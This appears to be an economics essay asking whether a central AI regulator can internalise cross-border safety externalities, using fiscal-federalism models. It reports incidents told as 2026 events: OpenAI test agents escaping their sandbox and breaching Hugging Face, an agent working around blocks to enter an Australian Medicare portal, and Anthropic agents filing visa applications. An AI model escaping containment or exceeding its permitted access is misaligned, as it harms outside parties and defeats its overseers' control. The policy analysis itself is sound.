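# Can a Central Regulator Internalise the Safety Externalities of Frontier AI?

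## What is a policy externality, and what would it mean to internalise one?

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Their newer models can work as agents, programs that carry out long tasks on a computer network with little human direction, and some can find and exploit security flaws. A mistake in one company's laboratory can therefore harm people who never bought its products and who live under a different government. Economists call this an externality, meaning a harm or benefit to people who had no part in the decision that caused it. The standard remedy is to give the decision to someone who answers for all the damage, which in AI safety usually means one regulator with authority over every developer. How well this works depends on which harms and benefits the regulator would take into account and who would influence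 it.

### An accident at one firm, a bill at another

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems. To measure the most they could do, it had made the models less likely to refuse requests and left off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity. OpenAI (2026) acknowledged on 21 July that the models had got out of their isolated test environment, reached the internet, and taken answers to the test from the servers of Hugging Face, a New York company that runs a platform where developers share models and datasets.

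Hugging Face had no part in the test. It had detected the intrusion and announced it five days earlier, without knowing whose models were responsible. The intruder had reached some internal datasets and several credentials, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), though the company found no tampering with the public models it hosts. Staff still had to rebuild compromised machines, replace credentials, bring in outside forensic specialists and reconstruct more than 17,000 recorded actions. The company also advised its users to replace their access tokens, so a little of the burden fell on them too.

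This is an externality between firms. When OpenAI decides how much to spend on isolating and monitoring a test, it has reason to weigh its own losses if something escapes, but it will weigh Hugging Face's losses only if something else gives it a reason to. The incident does not prove that OpenAI would have been more careful had it expected to pay for Hugging Face's losses. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), citing OpenAI's own technical report, reports that the company missed or failed to act on several warning signs in the preceding weeks. That could be simple oversight, which hurts the careless firm too.

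Internalising an externality means making a decision-maker weigh effects it would otherwise ignore. This does not necessarily eliminate the harm, because a developer that expected to pay for every intrusion would still run some risky tests if they were worth more to it than the amount it expected to pay.

Liability is the simplest instrument for internalising an externality, but it has done little in this case so far. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power and a full record of what the agents did. At the end of July OpenAI had committed to neither, and nothing could force it to, according to The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it*. Delangue described the talks as good but ruled out suing. He told CNN that a firm of about 200 people has neither the resources nor the wish for long litigation against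 the largest developers (reported in iXBT, *Hugging Face потребовала от OpenAI $100 млн после инцидента с ИИ-атакой*, 2026).

Others did sue OpenAI. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a New York non-profit, filed a complaint on 29 September seeking a court order against further unauthorised access but no damages, and Hugging Face is not a party (Constantin, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*, 2026). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued on 16 November. He alleges that OpenAI tested experimental technology without adequate safeguards for the public; OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major laboratory has found (Khaleej Times, *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public*, 2026).

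In the California case, the state asks for $2,500 per violation from each defendant, and OpenAI has told the attorney general's office that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. These are the company's own reports, not confirmed attacks. If a court treated each as a single violation, the penalty would come to about $200,000 per defendant, a five-hundredth of what Delangue asked for. No court has ruled yet, and one could count violations quite differently. The state also wants OpenAI to surrender any profits from the alleged misconduct, which might be far more than the penalties.

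Such gaps are part of the usual case for regulation. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) bases its proposals for frontier AI partly on the assumption that developers' incentives do not match the public interest. But a regulator has its own constituency and may overlook people outside it, just as a firm does.

### From firms to jurisdictions

A policy externality is an effect that one jurisdiction's rules have on people in another, and that the rule-makers have no electoral reason to consider. OpenAI is a Californian company and Hugging Face a New York one. If California's legislature had required stricter isolation of dangerous tests, much of the benefit would have gone to people who cannot vote in California. Pennsylvania's attorney general announced in *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* that he had joined a coalition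 of 15 states demanding answers from the company, but Pennsylvanians have no say in California's testing rules.

Lax rules in one place create risks for people elsewhere, including in other countries. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent researching public medical spending worked around blocks to get into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurer. The portal held aggregated figures and no patient histories. OpenAI did not notify the Australian government until 10 September, and the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, told reporters he was deeply disappointed by the delay (Jose and Thomas, 2026, *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’*). An American rule requiring prompt notification would have protected Australians, but it would not have won American legislators any votes.

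A policy externality makes officials likely, but not certain, to neglect outsiders, because they have reasons to act other than the electoral ones in the definition. Bonta's complaint, for example, includes the Australian intrusions, so Californian taxpayers are paying for a case that rests partly on harm to foreigners.

Developers can also practise regulatory arbitrage, or threaten to, by moving or restructuring an activity so that weaker rules apply to it. If a state tightens its rules and a laboratory leaves, the state loses jobs and tax revenue while its residents stay as exposed as before, since an agent with internet access can reach them from anywhere. Legislators who foresee this may never pass the rule. The threat to leave is weaker if the rule covers every developer that sells in the state, rather than every developer that operates there, because a developer can then escape the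 rule only by giving up the market. But a sales rule covers internal testing only if lawmakers make conduct during testing a condition of sale, and one of the models in the Hugging Face attack was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release.

Safeguards also slow development. OpenAI said its tightened controls after the incident came "at the cost of research velocity". A developer that skips such controls gets its next model sooner, and its rivals must hurry or fall behind, even those whose governments would have preferred caution. A lax rule in one country therefore increases the competitive disadvantage that a strict rule imposes in another. A rule that slows one developer has a less certain effect on the rest, since it might ease the pressure on them or just hand them the lead. Jose and Thomas note that Anthropic, Google and Meta have also disclosed incidents. This is equally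 consistent with competitors pushing each other to hurry and with a technical problem that nobody has solved.

Knowledge also crosses borders, and this externality is beneficial. Schuett and colleagues assume that regulators have limited expertise and access to information, and that many safety practices are still immature. They therefore recommend broad principles at first and more specific rules as understanding improves. Once one regulator has done the work of investigating, others can use what it learned. For example, OpenAI gave its count of lost-control incidents to one state's attorney general, who put it in a public complaint that any government can read. A jurisdiction that considers only its own residents will do too little of this work, for the same reason that it will do too little to contain the risks it exports.

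### The effect of opposite sign

The argument so far suggests that rules will be too weak, but strict rules also affect people outside the jurisdiction. They raise developers' costs, which customers elsewhere pay through higher prices, and they delay products that people elsewhere would have used. A legislature that considers only its own residents has no electoral reason to weigh those losses either.

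The Hugging Face incident is a small example. When the company's staff tried to analyse the attack with commercial frontier models, the providers' guardrails blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator quoting malicious code from an attacker writing it. Hugging Face instead did the work on its own machines with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download). The providers had chosen those guardrails themselves, but a law requiring them would have obstructed Hugging Face in the same way, wherever it was based. Hugging Face added that it was not arguing against safety measures on hosted models, and the episode is hardly an argument against them, but it does show that a safeguard can hinder an outsider at a bad moment.

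A central regulator that answered to everyone affected would count both the risks and the costs that fall outside the local jurisdiction. Whether its rules were stricter than local ones would depend on whether local rule-makers had neglected the risks or the costs more. If harm spreads widely while the costs of precaution fall on the local developer, local rules will be too lax and a central regulator should tighten them. If the costs fall mostly on customers abroad, it should loosen them. If both spread in the same proportions, a local regulator weighs them in the right ratio and reaches the right answer by itself. Centralisation alone therefore does not determine whether rules become stricter or looser, and in formal models the result depends on further conditions.

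### What "centralisation" can mean

People who want a central AI regulator may want to move authority to a higher level of government, such as from California to the federal government or from the federal government to an international body. They may want a single agency to take over powers now scattered among several. Or they may want to give one body exclusive power, so that nobody else can regulate the same conduct.

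Moving authority to a higher level of government, placing it in a single agency, and making it exclusive are separate choices. Congress could pass a national testing requirement and let every state enforce it and add to it, which would move authority up without creating an agency or excluding anyone. California could merge its own AI functions into one office without moving any authority up. Congress could also forbid states to regulate frontier models without setting up a federal regulator, leaving the federal government with exclusive power that it doesn't use. The economic argument about externalities supports moving authority to a higher level because that widens the set of people the rule-maker answers to. It gives no direct support to a single agency and only qualified support to exclusive power.

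In the United States, federal authority can be made exclusive through pre-emption, in which federal law overrides state law. In September 2025 the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates communications networks, opened an inquiry that state officials saw as a step towards pre-empting their AI laws. California Attorney General Bonta and 23 other attorneys general opposed it that December, according to his office's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC’s Inquiry into State AI Preemption* (2025). Such pre-emption would remove state rules even if the commission put no safety rules in their place.

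Federal law can also displace state law in part. A federal floor is a national minimum that states may exceed, and a federal ceiling is a national rule that they may not exceed. Suppose Washington sets the number of safety tests before release at five, while California would choose eight and another state two. With *x* for a state's own choice and *n* for the national number, a floor produces max(*x*, *n*) and a ceiling produces min(*x*, *n*):

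| National rule of five tests | State that wants eight | State that wants two |
|---|---|---|
| Floor only | 8 | 5 |
| Ceiling only | 5 | 2 |
| Floor and ceiling together | 5 | 5 |

The term "national standard" could refer to either a floor, which addresses the risk that lax states impose on other states, or a ceiling, which addresses the costs that strict states impose on them. A ceiling without a floor does nothing about the risk from lax states.

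Any of these arrangements can also suffer regulatory capture, in which the regulated industry's influence produces a policy outcome against the public interest. This definition excludes lobbying that gives a regulator accurate information and leads to a better rule, as well as weak rules that officials adopt because they have honestly misjudged the danger. Outsiders will find it hard to distinguish these cases from capture when, as Schuett and colleagues assume, the regulator knows less than the companies and has to learn from them. A captured rule-maker fails its own voters, whereas one with a policy externality may serve them faithfully while neglecting everyone else. Widening the jurisdiction corrects the externality but does not reduce capture, and may make it worse.

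### How much of the harm each government counts

Capture aside, if a government counts all harm to its own residents and none to anyone else, the share of global harm it counts depends on how that harm is distributed. If harm fell evenly per person, California would count about 0.5% of it and the United States about 4.1%. These shares use the United States Census Bureau's 2024 estimates of about 39.4 million and 340 million residents, and the United Nations' estimate of about 8.2 billion people worldwide that year. If harm instead followed gross domestic product (GDP), the shares would be about 3.7% and 26%, based on the Bureau of Economic Analysis's 2024 figures of about $4.1 trillion for California and $29.2 trillion for the country, and a World Bank global total of roughly $111 trillion.

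| How harm spreads | California's share of American harm | California's share of world harm | United States' share of world harm | Increase from state to nation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By population | 12% | 0.5% | 4% | about 9 times |
| By GDP | 14% | 3.7% | 26% | about 7 times |

The spillover, κ, is the share of a policy's benefit that falls outside the jurisdiction adopting it. Measured by population, κ is about 0.995 for California and 0.96 for the United States. Moving authority from California to the federal government multiplies the share of the world's harm that the regulator counts by about nine, but most of the harm still falls outside the jurisdiction. This is true even when measured by GDP, which lowers the American κ to 0.74.

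Suppose a safeguard would prevent $10 billion of expected harm worldwide each year, and a developer in California would bear the whole cost. If harm is distributed by population, California counts about $48 million of the benefit and the United States counts about $415 million. At a cost of $200 million, California would reject the safeguard and the federal government would adopt it, so moving authority to the federal level corrects the mistake. At $1 billion, both would reject it, even though the worldwide benefit is ten times the cost. If harm is instead distributed by GDP, California counts about $370 million and would adopt the $200 million safeguard without federal help, while the United States counts about $2.6 billion and would adopt the safeguard at either cost.

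A different spread of costs can produce the opposite error. Suppose a rule costs $12 billion and prevents the same $10 billion of harm, but 98% of the cost falls on foreign users who wait longer for products. If the benefit is divided by population, Washington weighs $240 million of domestic cost against $415 million of domestic benefit and adopts a rule that leaves the world worse off.

Neither measure describes real harm very well. Deaths would follow population more closely, and damage from cyberattacks probably depends on where valuable computer systems are, which would push the American share above 4%. The size of the harm matters at least as much as its spread. If the billion-dollar safeguard prevented $1 trillion of expected harm a year, California's half a per cent would be worth nearly $5 billion, which would give the state ample reason to require it alone. An externality distorts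 a decision only if counting the neglected share would have changed it. For the very worst outcomes, a government that believed the estimates would have reason to act even if it ignored harm to foreigners. Its failure to act would have to come from disbelief, the fear that developers will leave, or the influence of the industry.

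## When does a central regulator do better than several independent ones?

We assume for now that every government serves its own residents faithfully and that no company lobbies it. A central regulator then takes into account effects that cross borders, but it may impose one rule on places that want different ones. The economist Wallace Oates built a theory of federalism on this trade-off in 1972. According to his decentralisation theorem, local governments do at least as well as a central government that provides a single level of a public good everywhere, if the good benefits only the place that provides it and costs the same whichever government provides it. *Fiscal Federalism in the Twenty-First Century* (Agrawal, Brueckner and Brülhart, 2024) explains that local governments provide too little when part of the benefit spills over to neighbours. Whether a central regulator does better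 then depends on the size of the spillover and on how much local preferences differ.

### Spillovers and local preferences

Timothy Besley and Stephen Coate model the trade-off with two districts of equal size. In our setting, each district is a state and its public good is safety effort, meaning the tests, inspections and containment measures that its government provides or requires. Each resident has an income *y*. Residents pay for *g* units of safety effort at a price of *p* each and spend the rest on themselves. The weight *m*, between 0 and 1, measures how much the average resident values safety relative to private spending. The spillover κ runs from 0, where residents gain only from their own state's effort, to 0.5, where they gain just as much from their neighbour's.

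A district acting alone chooses *g* to maximise

(1 − m) ln(y − pg) + m(1 − κ) ln g

The logarithms make each extra unit worth less than the one before. Residents also benefit from the neighbour's effort, but their own government cannot control it and leaves it out of the calculation. The best choice is

g = m(1 − κ)y / ((1 − mκ)p)

Oates's central government chooses one level for both districts and adds up the welfare of everyone in them. The spillover drops out, because any benefit that leaves one district arrives in the other. If the two districts have weights m₁ and m₂, the centre chooses

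g = (m₁ + m₂)y / 2p

Suppose two identical districts have an income of 100, a price of 1 and *m* = 0.2. Without spillovers, each district provides 20 units, and so does the centre. At κ = 0.5, each district provides only 11.1 units, because half the benefit now goes to people it does not count, while the centre still provides 20. Residents of the separate districts would need about 3% more income to be as well off as under the centre. When districts are identical, a uniform rule suits everyone and the centre does better at any spillover above zero.

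Now suppose residents of one state care less about safety (*m* = 0.1) and residents of the other care more (*m* = 0.3). The centre still provides 20, which is too much for the first state and too little for the second.

| Spillover κ | First state alone | Second state alone | Uniform central level | Better system, with the gain as a share of income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 30 | 20 | Separate states, about 3% |
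| 0.24 | 7.8 | 24.6 | 20 | Almost level |
| 0.5 | 5.3 | 17.6 | 20 | Centre, about 6% |

Total welfare is higher under a central regulator once κ exceeds about 0.24. With a smaller difference in preferences, 0.15 against 0.25, the threshold falls to about 0.18. Somewhat surprisingly, widening the difference to 0.05 against 0.35 leaves the threshold near 0.24. Under independent regulation, the indifferent state now does so little that its neighbour suffers, and this offsets the larger welfare loss from uniform rules under a central regulator.

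For frontier AI, the spillover is probably far above any of these crossings. If harm is proportional to population, κ is about 0.96 even for the United States. Two equal districts cannot produce a κ that high, but the formula for a district acting alone works with any number of neighbours. In a world of 25 countries of equal size and income, κ could reach 0.96, and a country with *m* = 0.2 would provide about 1 unit where a common government would provide 20. The weights are invented, so the size of the gap means little, but a central regulator is still very likely to do better unless countries disagree very sharply about how much safety they want.

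A central government can also correct the shortfall without taking over the decision. Oates proposed matching grants, in which the centre pays a share of whatever a local government spends, and Agrawal and colleagues note that the right share rises with the spillover. In the identical-district example with κ = 0.5, a grant covering half the cost would bring each state back to 20. Matching grants could work for a state's own inspectors or testing laboratory, but they suit containment rules less well because developers bear most of the cost of those rules and the state treasury bears very little.

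In some models, the districts don't need a central regulator. Agrawal and colleagues describe one by Ogawa and Wildasin in which industry pollutes its own district and, less heavily, the neighbouring one. A district that taxes the industry drives some of it away and gets cleaner air, and this benefit exactly offsets the usual incentive to keep taxes low. Agrawal and colleagues suspect that such results are exceptions. This one would also not carry over well to AI agents, because residents gain from the industry leaving only if distance protects them, and distance would not protect them from an agent with internet access.

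### When the least careful developer sets the risk

In Oates's framework, a unit of safety effort helps no matter which state makes it. In 1983 Jack Hirshleifer described another kind of public good, which economists call the weakest-link case. His example was a low-lying island where each landowner builds the sea wall along his own stretch of coast. The sea comes in at the lowest stretch, so a landowner gains nothing by building higher than his neighbours.

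If the example with weights of 0.1 and 0.3 is changed to a weakest-link problem, both states get the protection of whichever effort is lower. The less concerned state stops at 10. The other would like 30, but it also stops at 10 because anything higher gives it no extra protection. A central government would set 20 for both. The less concerned state would lose slightly, and the other would gain more than that loss. The centre does better however far apart their preferences are, because effort above the minimum is wasted and a uniform rule therefore suppresses no useful variation.

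However, a weakest-link problem does not always require a central regulator. Two identical states with *m* = 0.2 could reach 20 on their own if each trusted the other to keep up. Neither could free-ride, because a state that cuts its effort reduces its own protection by the same amount. The problem is jurisdictions that care less or face higher costs, and one strict government can do little about them.

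How closely frontier AI fits this pattern depends on how unequal the developers' risks are. Suppose five developers each run an independent yearly risk of a catastrophic accident, 0.1% at four of them and 5% at the fifth. The chance of at least one accident is about 5.4%. If a strict state eliminated the risk at the four careful developers, the total would still be 5%, whereas bringing the fifth down to 0.1% would cut the total to 0.5%. But if all five ran a risk of 1%, the total would be 4.9%, and halving the risk at any one of them would cut it to 4.4%. When risks are equal, a single strict jurisdiction can therefore reduce the total roughly in proportion to the number of developers it covers.

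Recent incidents look more like the second case. By late August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute had all announced serious failures to contain AI agents, according to LawAI (2026), a research institute that co-hosted an event on them. A rule covering only OpenAI would have missed the other three, and one covering only companies would have missed the institute, a government testing body. The incidents therefore support broad coverage, but they don't show that one reckless developer sets the risk for everyone. They give only limited support for moving authority to Washington, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all have their headquarters in California, which could regulate much of the American industry by itself for as long as the companies stayed. A federal regulator could also regulate companies that left for another state, but it would have no more power than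 California over a careless laboratory abroad.

Safety may depend on the number of developers as well as on how careful each one is. Dziuda, who co-wrote a University of Chicago working paper on the race to build artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people across most intellectual work), suggests limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain so that they can pursue both safety and new capabilities, according to UChicago Harris, the university's public policy school. If one state tried this alone, the next entrant would probably set up in another, so the policy needs a regulator with authority over the whole market.

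### Covering only the companies that use the models

A regulator could cover every state and still leave out part of the industry. Frontier developers sell much of their technology through other companies, which adapt a general-purpose model to a particular job, such as summarising doctors' notes. Those companies are an obvious place to put a safety standard because they know how customers will use the product. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025; since published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*) shows how a standard that applies only to them can make the product less safe than no standard at all.

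In their model, the developer moves first and invests in a system's performance and safety. The second company then adds to both, sells the product and splits the revenue with the developer. In the simplest version, the two companies split revenue equally, each unit of safety brings in one unit of revenue, and each company's cost is the square of the amount of safety it adds. Without regulation, the developer provides 0.25 units of safety and the second company adds another 0.25, for a total of 0.5.

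Suppose a regulator now requires the second company to sell nothing below 0.4, a minimum the product already exceeds. The developer knows that the second company must reach 0.4 whatever safety level it starts from, so the developer can stop investing in safety. Its half of the revenue from safety falls from 0.25 to 0.2, but it saves a cost of 0.0625, so it is better off. The second company does all the safety work itself and stops at the legal minimum, so safety falls from 0.5 to 0.4. With these numbers, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 reduces safety.

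Laufer and colleagues find the same effect when the two companies can bargain over how to divide the revenue. They also prove that in every game in a broad class with this type of cost, some weak standard on the second company will backfire. This result holds if the companies would invest in both safety and performance without regulation, and if improving one does not make the other too much more expensive. A minimum standard on the developer alone never backfires in their model.

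Rules on both companies can do better still. In the same example, if the regulator requires safety levels of 0.5 from the developer and 1 from the finished product, safety doubles and each company's net return from its safety work rises from about 0.19 to 0.25. Both companies would have liked this arrangement from the start, but neither could trust the other to do its part until regulation made it binding.

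In Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, Laufer cautions that the model does not measure the effect of any existing law. The model also treats a unit of safety as the same whoever supplies it, although he points out that the second company cannot easily find flaws inherited from the developer's model. It does not cover accidents like the one at Hugging Face, which happened during testing, before any second company had a product to sell. Where the model does apply, it is a reason not to leave safety to separate health, finance and transport regulators while nobody regulates the developer. A single agency could close that gap, but two agencies that agreed on their standards could do so equally well.

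### Competition and experiment

The classic argument for having many governments comes from Charles Tiebout, who suggested in 1956 that people reveal what they want from government by moving to a place that provides it. People who want good schools and will pay for them gather in one town, people who prefer low taxes gather in another, and each town can then suit its residents. Agrawal and colleagues report mixed evidence for this. Banzhaf and Walsh found that people move towards places where toxic pollution has fallen. But Rhode and Strumpf expected such moves to make local communities less alike over time, and found that they had grown more alike.

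Even where sorting works, it offers little protection from frontier AI, because an escaped agent can still reach people who move to a stricter state. Tiebout's argument applies better to rules whose effects stay local, such as rules on whether a state's schools may use AI tutors.

Governments may also compete without anybody moving. Breton, in *An Introduction to Decentralization Failure*, doubts that people can choose a government by moving, because they live under several layers at once and may like their city's services but not their state's. He prefers a mechanism from Pierre Salmon, in which voters judge their own government by comparing it with others. If one state's officials uncovered a concealed accident and another's did not, voters in the second state could ask why. With a single national regulator, voters could only make comparisons with foreign governments.

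Several regulators can also try different rules and learn from the results. In 1932 Supreme Court Justice Louis Brandeis called the states laboratories that could test new policies "without risk to the rest of the country". Cai and Treisman (2007), in *Political decentralization and policy experimentation*, mention that this idea has been used to defend state control over matters from medical marijuana to jury procedure. Brandeis's assurance about risk is doubtful for AI, however. A state can try a stricter reporting rule without endangering anyone, but if it tries looser containment, the rest of the country shares the risk.

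Independent regulators also need a reason to experiment. *Experimentation in Federal Systems* (Callander and Harstad, 2013) studies two districts that can each pay for a policy trial and can copy each other's successes. Suppose a trial succeeds with probability *q* = 0.5 and costs *k* = 0.3, and a successful policy is worth 1 to each district. A district on its own would run the trial, since the expected benefit of 0.5 exceeds the cost. But if an identical neighbour is already running one, a second trial helps only when it succeeds and the first fails, which happens with probability *q*(1 − *q*) = 0.25. The expected benefit to the district is then less than the cost, so it waits and copies. The second trial would still be worthwhile for the two districts together, because each would gain 0.25 and their combined gain of 0.5 exceeds the cost.

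Differences between the districts make this problem smaller. Suppose the neighbour's policy fits local conditions badly, so that copying it forfeits *c* of its value. A district will then run its own trial if

q(1 − q) + q²c ≥ k

which in the example means a *c* of at least 0.2. With *c* at exactly 0.2 both districts run trials, and each expects a net gain of 0.40. Two identical districts, one experimenting and the other copying, average only 0.35. They could get 0.45 each if both ran trials, but neither has the incentive. Callander and Harstad therefore conclude that somewhat different districts may learn more from each other than very similar ones do.

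Districts can also create such differences on purpose. Callander and Harstad show that when two districts are fairly alike, each may choose a policy its neighbour will dislike, even if that policy suits its own needs less well, so that the neighbour has to run its own trial. For example, a state might tailor its incident-reporting rule so closely to its own agencies that no other state could easily use it. The trials would go ahead, but other states would learn less from them.

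Their remedy is a central government that lets districts experiment first and then imposes one of the tested policies on everyone. The prospect of this turns the trials into a tournament. Each district wants its own policy to win, so it has reason to choose one that others could accept. The drawback is that forcing a district to abandon a rule that works is wasteful in itself. In a summary by the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2015), Callander describes such guidance as "integral to having the laboratories working to their maximum effect".

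In the symmetric case, the tournament encourages more trials only when a trial is more likely to fail than to succeed. Separate districts both experiment if the mismatch *c* is at least (*k* − *q*(1 − *q*)) / *q*². The prospect of a uniform rule changes the divisor to *q*/2, which is larger only when *q* is below 0.5. With *q* = 0.3 and *k* = 0.25, the required mismatch falls from 0.44 to 0.27. With *q* = 0.8 and *k* = 0.3, it rises from 0.22 to 0.35, because a district may now run a successful trial and still have to adopt its neighbour's policy. Many AI safety practices are immature, so new rules seem more likely to fail than to succeed, which favours a period of state experiment followed by a national standard. That period would have to be short, since results from one generation of models may be of little use in regulating the next.

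### Does a central regulator have to impose uniform rules?

The case for separate regulators has so far assumed that a central regulator must treat everyone alike. Besley and Coate question that assumption. With no spillovers, a central government that cared about everyone's welfare could set 10 units of effort in one state and 30 in the other, exactly as the states would for themselves. At κ = 0.24, where separate states and a uniform rule do almost equally well, it could set about 14.1 and 26.5, with each state paying for its own effort. This would improve on both systems by roughly 1.2% of income.

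The centre would not even need to know much about the second state. If it set only a floor of 14, the first state would provide 14 and the second would keep to the 24.6 it chooses for itself, which would capture nearly all of the same gain. *Fiscal federalism* models can reach a similar design from a different assumption. *Tobin Meets Oates* supposes that people want everyone to have a decent minimum of some public service, and finds that a central minimum with local additions outperforms the alternatives for a relevant range of such preferences.

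Breton disputes Oates's view that central government means uniform provision more or less by definition. As Breton recounts it, Oates reasoned that a centre that reproduced every local choice would be a federal system under another name. Breton's counterexamples come from Canada, where the federal government pursues different fishing policies on the Atlantic and Pacific coasts and sets minimum standards for public health programmes that the provinces run in their own ways. He adds that some services, such as national defence, are uniform by nature. Containment of a frontier model seems to be one of these, because a laboratory cannot keep an agent away from Californians while letting it reach Texans. A uniform standard for rules of this kind therefore removes few options that a state could have used.

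Callander and Harstad defend the assumption as a description of how central governments behave, citing supporting empirical work and a theoretical account by Harstad of why those governments might harmonise policy. They acknowledge that a benevolent and powerful centre could instead tell each district which policy to try and when, and get the best possible set of experiments.

On these assumptions, a central regulator can copy anything that independent regulators do well, and do better wherever effects cross borders. If it lacked local knowledge, a benevolent regulator could ask local officials or let them decide. A convincing case against centralisation therefore has to rest on politics, so Besley and Coate replace the benevolent planner with a legislature whose members answer to their own districts.

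## What do political incentives do to a central regulator's choices?

In Besley and Coate's model, two districts each elect one of their own residents to a legislature. The legislature sets safety effort in both districts and charges every taxpayer the same amount for it. Each member answers only to their own district, so they want high safety effort there and value effort in the other district only for the benefit that spills over to their own. They also know that the other district will pay half the bill.

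### Who gets the safety effort?

Besley and Coate assume that one representative is chosen at random to hold power, with equal odds for each district, rather than modelling the bargaining between members. They do this because it is hard to predict which members will form the ruling coalition. The representative in power maximises μ times their own welfare plus (1 − μ) times the other representative's. At μ = 1 they ignore the other representative, much as a bare majority, which political scientists call a minimum winning coalition, might pass a law that favours only its own districts. At μ = 1/2 they give both districts equal weight. Members might do this out of reciprocity, since they expect to lose power at some point and will want the same treatment.

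If both representatives put the same weight λ on safety, the winner chooses

home district: (2λy/p) × [μ(1 − κ) + (1 − μ)κ]

other district: (2λy/p) × [μκ + (1 − μ)(1 − κ)]

The table gives the results for an income of 100, a price of 1 and λ fixed at 0.2. The first number in each pair is for the district in power.

| Spillover κ | Narrow coalition (μ = 1) | Partial reciprocity (μ = 0.75) | Full reciprocity (μ = 0.5) |
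|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 and 0 | 30 and 10 | 20 and 20 |
| 0.1 | 36 and 4 | 28 and 12 | 20 and 20 |
| 0.3 | 28 and 12 | 24 and 16 | 20 and 20 |
| 0.5 | 20 and 20 | 20 and 20 | 20 and 20 |

Residents of both districts pay 20 in tax in every case, so with a narrow coalition and κ = 0.1, the losing district pays as much as the winner but gets a ninth as much effort. At κ = 0.5, a unit of effort is worth the same to everyone wherever it goes, so the winner gains nothing from favouritism. Each district then gets 20 units of effort, as a benevolent planner would choose.

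Favouritism does substantial harm when spillovers are small. At κ = 0.1, two separate districts would provide about 18 units each. Residents who did not know which district would win power would need about 11% more income to be as well off under the narrow coalition as under separate districts. The coalition does better than separate districts only once κ exceeds about 0.33, whereas Oates's benevolent centre did better at any spillover above zero when districts were identical.

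Full reciprocity removes the favouritism but creates a problem economists call strategic delegation, in which voters elect someone whose tastes differ from their own because they expect this to improve the bargain. Suppose there are no spillovers and voters in both districts have a taste of 0.2. Each district pays only half the cost of its own effort, so its voters want more effort than they would choose if they paid for all of it. A representative who shared their tastes would hold back for the neighbour's sake. Voters in both districts therefore elect someone with a taste of about 0.33, and both districts end up with 33 units when they would have been happier with 20. A larger spillover weakens this incentive, because a representative with a stronger taste also provides more for the neighbour at the voters' expense. At κ = 0.5, voters pick someone with the same tastes as themselves. With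 full reciprocity, the centre does better than separate districts once κ exceeds about 0.23.

Lockwood reached a parallel result in 2001. According to Janeba and Wilson's *Optimal Fiscal Federalism in the Presence of Tax Competition* (2010), the legislature in his model chooses among regional projects, and its choices respond too little to how much each region's own residents would benefit. Janeba and Wilson note that Oates, Lockwood, and Besley and Coate all imply that decentralisation is more efficient only if spillovers are small enough. Janeba and Wilson's own model replaces spillovers with competition for mobile capital. In its main version, leaving some public goods to the regions is always best, because a region that pays for only a few goods needs only a low tax and has little reason to fear driving capital away. But each good in this model benefits only the region that receives it,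 so the result applies to AI rules with local effects and hardly at all to containment.

Large spillovers also make it easier for districts to agree to a central government. *Centralized and decentralized provision of public goods* (Feidler and Staal, 2008) lets the two districts differ in size and requires a majority in each to approve centralisation. Suppose one district has a quarter of the population and the centre must treat both alike. Centralisation raises total welfare once κ passes about 0.2, but the larger district votes against it until κ reaches about 0.31, because it would help to pay for the smaller district's public goods.

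Even when both districts share the benefits of safety fully, they can still conflict over how much safety they want. If one district has a taste for safety of 0.1 and the other 0.3, a narrow coalition sets safety at either 10 or 30 for both, depending on which district wins. With full reciprocity, the less concerned district elects someone who does not value safety at all, the other elects someone with a taste of 0.6, and the result is 30. Both outcomes are worse than the planner's choice of 20 but better than separate regulation. The gain over separate regulation is about 2.5% of income with a narrow coalition and 3.5% with full reciprocity, compared with 6% under the planner.

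The harm from an escaped AI agent is probably about as widely shared as any harm can be, so favouritism between districts should matter least here. Some favouritism will remain, because a testing laboratory brings jobs to one place and the cost of containment falls mainly where developers work, whereas in the model that cost is spread evenly. But the most serious political failures in AI safety are likely to come from factors outside the model, such as people who have no representative and harms that may come after an election.

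### Foreign victims and rare disasters

Every district in the model has a seat in the legislature, but Australians have no seat in the US Congress. Elected US officials therefore have little to gain from a safeguard that is worth its cost only if benefits to people abroad are counted.

American officials have described their aims in national terms. On 4 October 2026 President Donald Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force", using his preferred name for artificial intelligence, partly to "protect the interests, and improve the lives, of all Americans", as quoted in Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* (2026). Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the Force. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) covers an interview in which he said officials intervened after Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State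 Department's website during testing. They immediately told the company to help those affected and fix their systems, he said. The victim was an American government department, so the case is a poor guide to what he would do for a foreign one.

Short terms of office create a similar gap. Suppose a catastrophe has a 1% chance of happening each year. Over thirty years the chance is about 26%, but a president who does nothing about it has a 96% chance of finishing a four-year term before it happens. A safeguard that halved the yearly risk would cut the chance of a catastrophe during that term from 3.9% to 2%. Voters could not observe that reduction, but developers would tell them about the safeguard's cost immediately.

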